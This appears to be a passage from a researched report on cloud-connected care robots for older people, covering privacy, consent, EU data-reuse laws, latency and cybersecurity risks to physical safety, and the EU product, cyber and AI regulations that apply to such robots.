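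The participants mentioned 41 types of data in total. Video recording came up in ten interviews and facial recognition in nine. One product manager described a robot that saved every conversation, along with what the person ate, how they slept and their son's phone number. A researcher described trying to capture data when families visited nursing homes at weekends. The total includes data that developers collected for research, such as questionnaires and ratings of trust. Participants who named any types named only about six each on average, and a single robot may not collect all 41. But "health variables" counts as one type and could include blood pressure, weight and medicines, so the number of separate measurements may be far higher.

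Participants described the user's choice as "all or nothing". Older people had helped design the robots but apparently had no say in how the robots would handle data. When people objected to some of the data collection, one company concluded that they were not good candidates for its product. The product manager with the talkative robot said that people had covered its camera, and that the one at home had been covered too, but supposed that anyone who brings a robot with cameras into the house probably cares less about privacy.

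Mannheim and colleagues see a dilemma behind this. A robot that stores nothing about people cannot recognise them later. One that stores personal data and goes online, as the Peccioli system does, can give the most personal help but carries the greatest risk. The study is good evidence of how developers think, but it didn't ask older people what they would choose. It also understates the GDPR's protections by saying that the law mainly defines duties towards the state. People can demand their data, object to some uses and sue for compensation, though this is difficult if they don't know that the data exist.

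Companies' own privacy terms don't help patients much. Researchers scored the terms of eight consumer robot companies against eight principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, giving up to 3 points for each. Dyson came first with 14 points out of 24 and Ecovacs last with 6. On limiting data collection, which included how a company obtained consent, six companies scored 0 and two scored 1. None of the eight named the third parties with which it shared data. The scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they did. The researchers had started with 15 companies, but five had published no privacy policy and two had policies that covered only their websites. Most of the robots were vacuum cleaners, toys or teaching aids, but one of the eight companies was SoftBank, whose Pepper robot works in healthcare centres. Its terms allowed people's spoken words to be shared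 with other companies, possibly outside Europe, to improve speech recognition.

Consent can be divided into smaller choices. One activity tracker asks for consent separately as the user turns on each feature. In Mannheim and colleagues' interviews, a researcher recalled a group of older people who at first wanted no data to leave the robot, but accepted sending health data to their doctor once they could decide who received which data. A care robot can't let people turn off the sensors that stop it from running into them, but it could let them refuse to have their data stored or reused. The GDPR may require this choice, because consent must be freely given, and it is hardly free if people who refuse to help train the maker's software lose their medication reminders.

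These controls call for caution. Mannheim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt more in control of their privacy went on to disclose more. Felzmann and colleagues found mixed evidence on transparency too. In some studies, people thought worse of a robot that explained itself. That gives companies a commercial reason to say little, even though accurate information may serve its purpose when it puts a patient off.

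### Reusing the data under new EU laws

In 2014, Bonaccorsi and colleagues suggested a secondary use for data from many assistive robots, which could show how flu and age-related diseases spread. That could be very useful, but residents who wear a transmitter to get reminders have not, by doing so, consented to take part in a public health study.

Under the GDPR, a new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis. A maker that uses care data to improve its product or train a model for all its robots changes from a processor to a controller. According to CMS, the European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training AI models, subject to a three-stage assessment and strong safeguards. The Board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous, since it may be possible to extract people's data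 from it. Health data still need to meet one of the stricter conditions, often explicit consent, which again raises the difficulties of obtaining consent from people with dementia.

Accident records are harder to reconcile with privacy. Engineers often keep complete sensor recordings to find faults, and the new product liability rules give companies another reason to keep them, but the recordings show everyone who was in the room. CMS suggests selective logging, anonymising data before storage and setting different deletion dates for different data. This seems right, although nobody can know in advance which part of a recording a court will need.

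The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data that it and its related services generate. In a care home, the user will usually be the home that owns or rents the robot, not the resident whose movements it records. The home can get the data from the maker or have the maker send it to another company, such as a competing repair service. The maker needs a contract with the user before it can use even the non-personal data. EU data protection law prevails if it conflicts with the Data Act, so the home still needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it can demand recordings of residents or staff. The right of access doesn't cover data that the robot processes in temporary memory and immediately discards, which gives makers a reason to store less.

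The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will have a larger effect on secondary use when most of its rules on this start to apply in March 2029. Researchers and companies will then be able to ask a public body for permission to use health data held by hospitals, care providers and others, and will work with the data in a secure computing environment. Raposo, in *How to train your robot*, lists training and testing algorithms among the permitted purposes, including algorithms in medical devices and AI systems, if they contribute to public health or to safe, high-quality care. The regulation covers data that medical devices generate automatically, so its coverage of a care robot's data may depend on whether the robot counts as a medical device.

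Patients will not have to consent to this reuse. They can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some public purposes. Not requiring consent helps research, because data from people with dementia would otherwise be missing from studies that might help them. But an opt-out protects only those who know about it, and a resident who could not follow the original consent form is unlikely to find the opt-out form. Someone else, most likely the care home or a relative, will have to raise it with them.

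In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and would narrow the meaning of personal data for a company that has no realistic way of identifying the person. A cloud host that stores encrypted files without the key might then legally hold no personal data, which would settle much of the argument about its role in the host's favour. A care home could not rely on the changes until the Parliament and the Council adopted them, and CMS's July 2026 guide was still based on the existing rules.

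## Does a cloud connection change what makes a care robot safe?

If a command from the cloud arrives late, a care robot could knock over a resident who is unsteady on their feet, whereas the same delay on a website would only annoy the user. Encryption can stop a cloud host from reading the resident's data, but it cannot prevent these delays. In 2021 Fosch-Villaronga and Tobias Mahler argued that EU law was not ready for such dangers because it governed physical safety and cybersecurity separately. The EU has since begun to regulate the two together, although most of the new rules do not apply yet.

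### How a remote service can lead to an injury

Suppose a robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second, a slow walking pace, when someone steps in front of it. It sends the camera image to a server and waits for the order to brake. If the round trip takes 250 milliseconds, the robot travels 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 metres before it starts to slow down. If it then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.32 metres before stopping, for a total of 0.52 metres. If a sensor on the robot triggered the brakes within 10 milliseconds, the total would be 0.33 metres. In a narrow corridor, that difference could determine whether the robot hits the person.

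Bonaccorsi and colleagues measured shorter delays, which at the same speed would add about 4 centimetres in Peccioli and 12 in Örebro. But roughly one request in 200 failed in Peccioli. A failed request does little harm if the robot only needs to know which room to visit, since it can try again a second later. But if a robot needed an order from the server to brake, the same failure rate would make it drive on in about one of every 200 emergencies.

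The emergency stop should therefore run on the robot, where a bumper or laser scanner can cut the motors without outside help. The robot also has to detect when it has lost contact with the server, usually with a time limit after which it slows down or stops. But stopping can be dangerous too. A robot lifting someone out of bed must be able to lower them gently without the cloud, and Fosch-Villaronga warns in *On Healthcare Robots* that a surgical robot that powers down during an operation can injure or kill the patient.

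An update can cause harm even when the connection works, as in the care-home example. An error in software that judges distances could hurt someone more directly, and every robot that uses the service may develop the same fault at once. A careful company tries an update on a few robots first and keeps the old version ready to restore.

A cloud connection can also expose a robot to intruders. Matellán, Rodríguez-Lera and Balsa, of the University of León, point out that the first version of ROS, a common framework for robot software, exchanged data without encryption because security was not among its original requirements. They think cloud robotics could be worse because the data also cross the internet. The specialists in *Exploring care robots' cybersecurity threats from care robotics specialists’ point of view* also saw the network connection as the main route for threats, chiefly remote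 access, spying and eavesdropping.

The cloud can also make a care robot safer. A large model on a server may recognise a person lying on the floor whom a small on-board computer would miss. The connection becomes a hazard mainly when the robot needs it to do something essential.

### A hospital robot and a children's companion

In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five vulnerabilities in the server software behind TUG, a robot from the American company Aethon that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals. According to Cynerio, an intruder could have driven the robots, held up deliveries of medicine or watched patients through the cameras. Aethon released corrected software, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no public exploit, advised hospitals to install it and keep the system off the internet. The server was normally in the hospital, so a robot can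 be exposed in this way without a connection to a distant cloud. The same flaws threatened both privacy and physical safety, which shows how hard it is to separate the two.

A cloud-connected robot can stop working even if nobody attacks it. The Californian company Embodied sold a talking robot called Moxie for about $800 to help children aged five to ten with social and emotional skills. Moxie's conversation depended on cloud services. In December 2024 Embodied told customers that an investment had fallen through, that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working. It sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Shortly afterwards it announced OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a replacement server on a computer at home.

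That was a decent remedy, but it relied on the goodwill of a failing company and on parents who could set up a server. A resident who depends on medication reminders could be physically harmed if such a service closed. A care home can reduce the risk by insisting on a long notice period and a basic offline mode, and perhaps by having the supplier deposit its server software with a third party.

### Safety and security under separate laws

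Safety usually means protecting living beings from harm, while security more often concerns data, networks, computers and money, as Monoscalco, Simeoni and colleagues explain in *Information Security in Medical Robotics* (2022). The EU laws that Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler examined in 2021 were divided the same way. Product safety law and the Medical Device Regulation dealt mainly with the robot, while the rules on network security and personal data dealt with the systems around it.

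This division left much of the security work to hospitals and care providers. Giansanti and Gulino (2021), in *The Cybersecurity and the Care Robots*, observe that providers had to manage security even though the robots on the market varied widely in their built-in protection. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a system of security certificates, but it was voluntary for manufacturers. Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler saw the lack of mandatory certification as a particular weakness and concluded that policymakers should treat cybersecurity as inseparable from safety.

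Care staff were not well prepared to fill the gap. Monoscalco and colleagues surveyed 316 physiotherapists in 2021. About a third worked with rehabilitation robots, but only 29 had been involved in cybersecurity. The respondents rated their training in robot security rules at 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 6. Because they volunteered for an online survey on cybersecurity, they may not be typical, but there is no obvious reason they would know less about the subject than their colleagues.

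Merging the two fields could delay security fixes. Safety assessors traditionally examine a fixed design, whereas security depends on changing the software quickly when somebody finds a weakness. If every security update needed a new safety approval, robots would run with known weaknesses for months. But Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler's conclusion does not require a single procedure for everything. It would be enough to check that neither an intrusion nor a security update can disable the emergency stop.

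### What ISO 13482 leaves out

Manufacturers often demonstrate safety by following a technical standard. The main one for care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014). It covers personal care robots in non-medical uses, in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. The Peccioli robot would count as a mobile servant.

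Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals write that the standard reduces the hazards of physical contact through requirements for a robot's shape, motion, energy supply and autonomous decisions. They object that therapy robots affect people mostly through social interaction, which the standard largely ignores. A robot like Moxie could pass every test for sharp edges and collisions and still distress a child if it permanently stopped talking.

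Fosch-Villaronga, Carlos José Calleja, Hadassah Drukarch and others extended the criticism in a later article, summarised by Leiden University (2023). They found that ISO 13482 did not address personal care safety sufficiently or comprehensively, and that sex, gender and age significantly influence how safe an interaction is. For instance, a push that a healthy adult would hardly notice might break a frail resident's hip.

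Some of this criticism faults the standard for deliberate limits. A standard for collisions is useful even if it does not cover loneliness, and medical devices have their own standards. But a care home may mistake compliance for proof that the robot is safe in every respect.

Fosch-Villaronga and Golia (2019) argue in *Robots, standards and the law* that engineers can apply standards more easily than abstract laws, but that most standards are voluntary and tend to reflect the interests of industry. Companies have the expertise and can afford to take part in writing them year after year, but consumer groups often cannot. Standards also change slowly. ISO marked this one for revision in July 2021, yet in September 2026 the StandICT catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as the latest.

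### When is a care robot a medical device?

The answer depends on how the manufacturer intends the robot to be used. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals give the example of HAL, a powered exoskeleton whose maker sells one version as a medical device and another for everyday activities. A device with both medical and non-medical purposes must meet the requirements for both, so a company cannot avoid the medical rules by adding a second use.

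On this test, a robot that repeats a reminder typed in by a caregiver is probably not a medical device, but it would become one if the maker sold it to detect seizures or adjust doses. Companies may have reasons to prefer either status. Avoiding the medical rules can bring a robot to market sooner, while accepting them may persuade health insurers to pay for it. A cloud connection makes the boundary easier to cross, because the supplier can add seizure detection on its server, which may give the robot a medical purpose without anyone physically modifying it.

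### What current law requires of the cloud

Four EU laws now cover most of this ground, though they exclude different robots and start at different times.

| Law | Main exclusions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Robots with no medical purpose | Since May 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation | Certain household appliances | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
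| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in products | Machinery, and products that need no outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), comes closest to what Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler wanted. A remote device that communicates with a machine must not create a hazardous situation, the machine's controls must withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and losing the network connection must not lead to danger. A robot that kept driving after it lost contact with its server would break these rules, whether the cause was an intruder, a power cut or an unpaid bill. Osborne Clarke's *Robotics at a global regulatory crossroads* (2025) adds that a connected robot must remain resilient throughout its life, including after software updates.

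Autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor receive information remotely. HMS Networks, which makes industrial networking equipment, links this requirement to the ability to stop the machines from a distance. A remote stop can only supplement the stop on the robot, because it too needs a working connection. The regulation goes further than ISO 13482 by requiring designers to consider the psychological stress of working alongside a machine, but that would hardly cover a child's attachment to one.

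Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, stresses that the regulation has no transition period after 20 January 2027. The regulation will generally exclude robot vacuum cleaners as household appliances, and it is debatable whether it will also exclude a companion robot for a private home. Such a robot would still have to meet the EU's general consumer product safety rules, which have included cybersecurity since December 2024.

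The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the cloud more directly. It treats remote data processing as part of the product if the manufacturer developed the software, or took responsibility for its development, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The location service in Peccioli would qualify if the robot's maker had written it, but Google Calendar would not, even though the reminders depended on it. Under product liability law, by contrast, a maker may be liable for another company's service simply because it agreed to its supply. A maker could therefore be liable for a location service that its security duties under the Act do not cover.

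Where the act covers a service, the manufacturer must assess the security risks, including those to users' health and safety, and protect essential functions even after an incident. It must normally provide security updates for at least five years, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a weakness. These duties are mandatory, which answers much of the 2021 criticism, but most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products without certification by an outside body. The act also doesn't oblige a company to keep a service running. A manufacturer that is closing down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, so a European family with a Moxie would be warned that the robot was going to stop working.

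A robot sold as a medical device falls under the Medical Device Regulation. Software with a medical purpose is itself a medical device, whether it runs in the robot or on a server. The manufacturer must manage the risks that arise when its software interacts with other systems, and specify what network and security measures the robot needs. Since January 2025, it has also had to give six months' notice before interrupting the supply of a device if the interruption could foreseeably cause serious harm. It is unclear whether closing the cloud service behind robots already sold would count as interrupting supply.

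### AI rules postponed to 2028

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy, which apply whether the system runs on the robot or in the cloud. Fosch-Villaronga complained in 2021 that the draft act's list of high-risk uses included nothing from healthcare. The complaint was only partly justified, because AI in a medical device could count as high-risk through a separate route for regulated products. That route covers AI that is the product itself or a safety component of it, if the product needs an outside assessment.

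In July 2026 the European Union changed that route with an amending regulation, the AI omnibus. It postponed the requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028 and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by the same date. Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, notes that manufacturers should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

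Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that the change leaves safeguards unsettled. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to notice a worker and leaves no record of why. Their fear that the Commission will produce a weaker version is reasonable, although the omnibus requires a consistent level of protection. But the wait until 2028 comes mainly from the postponement, which would have affected machinery even if it had stayed under the AI Act. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, also concludes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

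Under the omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could matter for cloud robots still directly under the AI Act. A supplier may alter the AI on its server every few weeks, so there will probably be disputes about which updates are significant.

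Medical robots may soon follow machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the medical-device rules. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act as well. The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on it in December 2026. Member states must also agree to any change.
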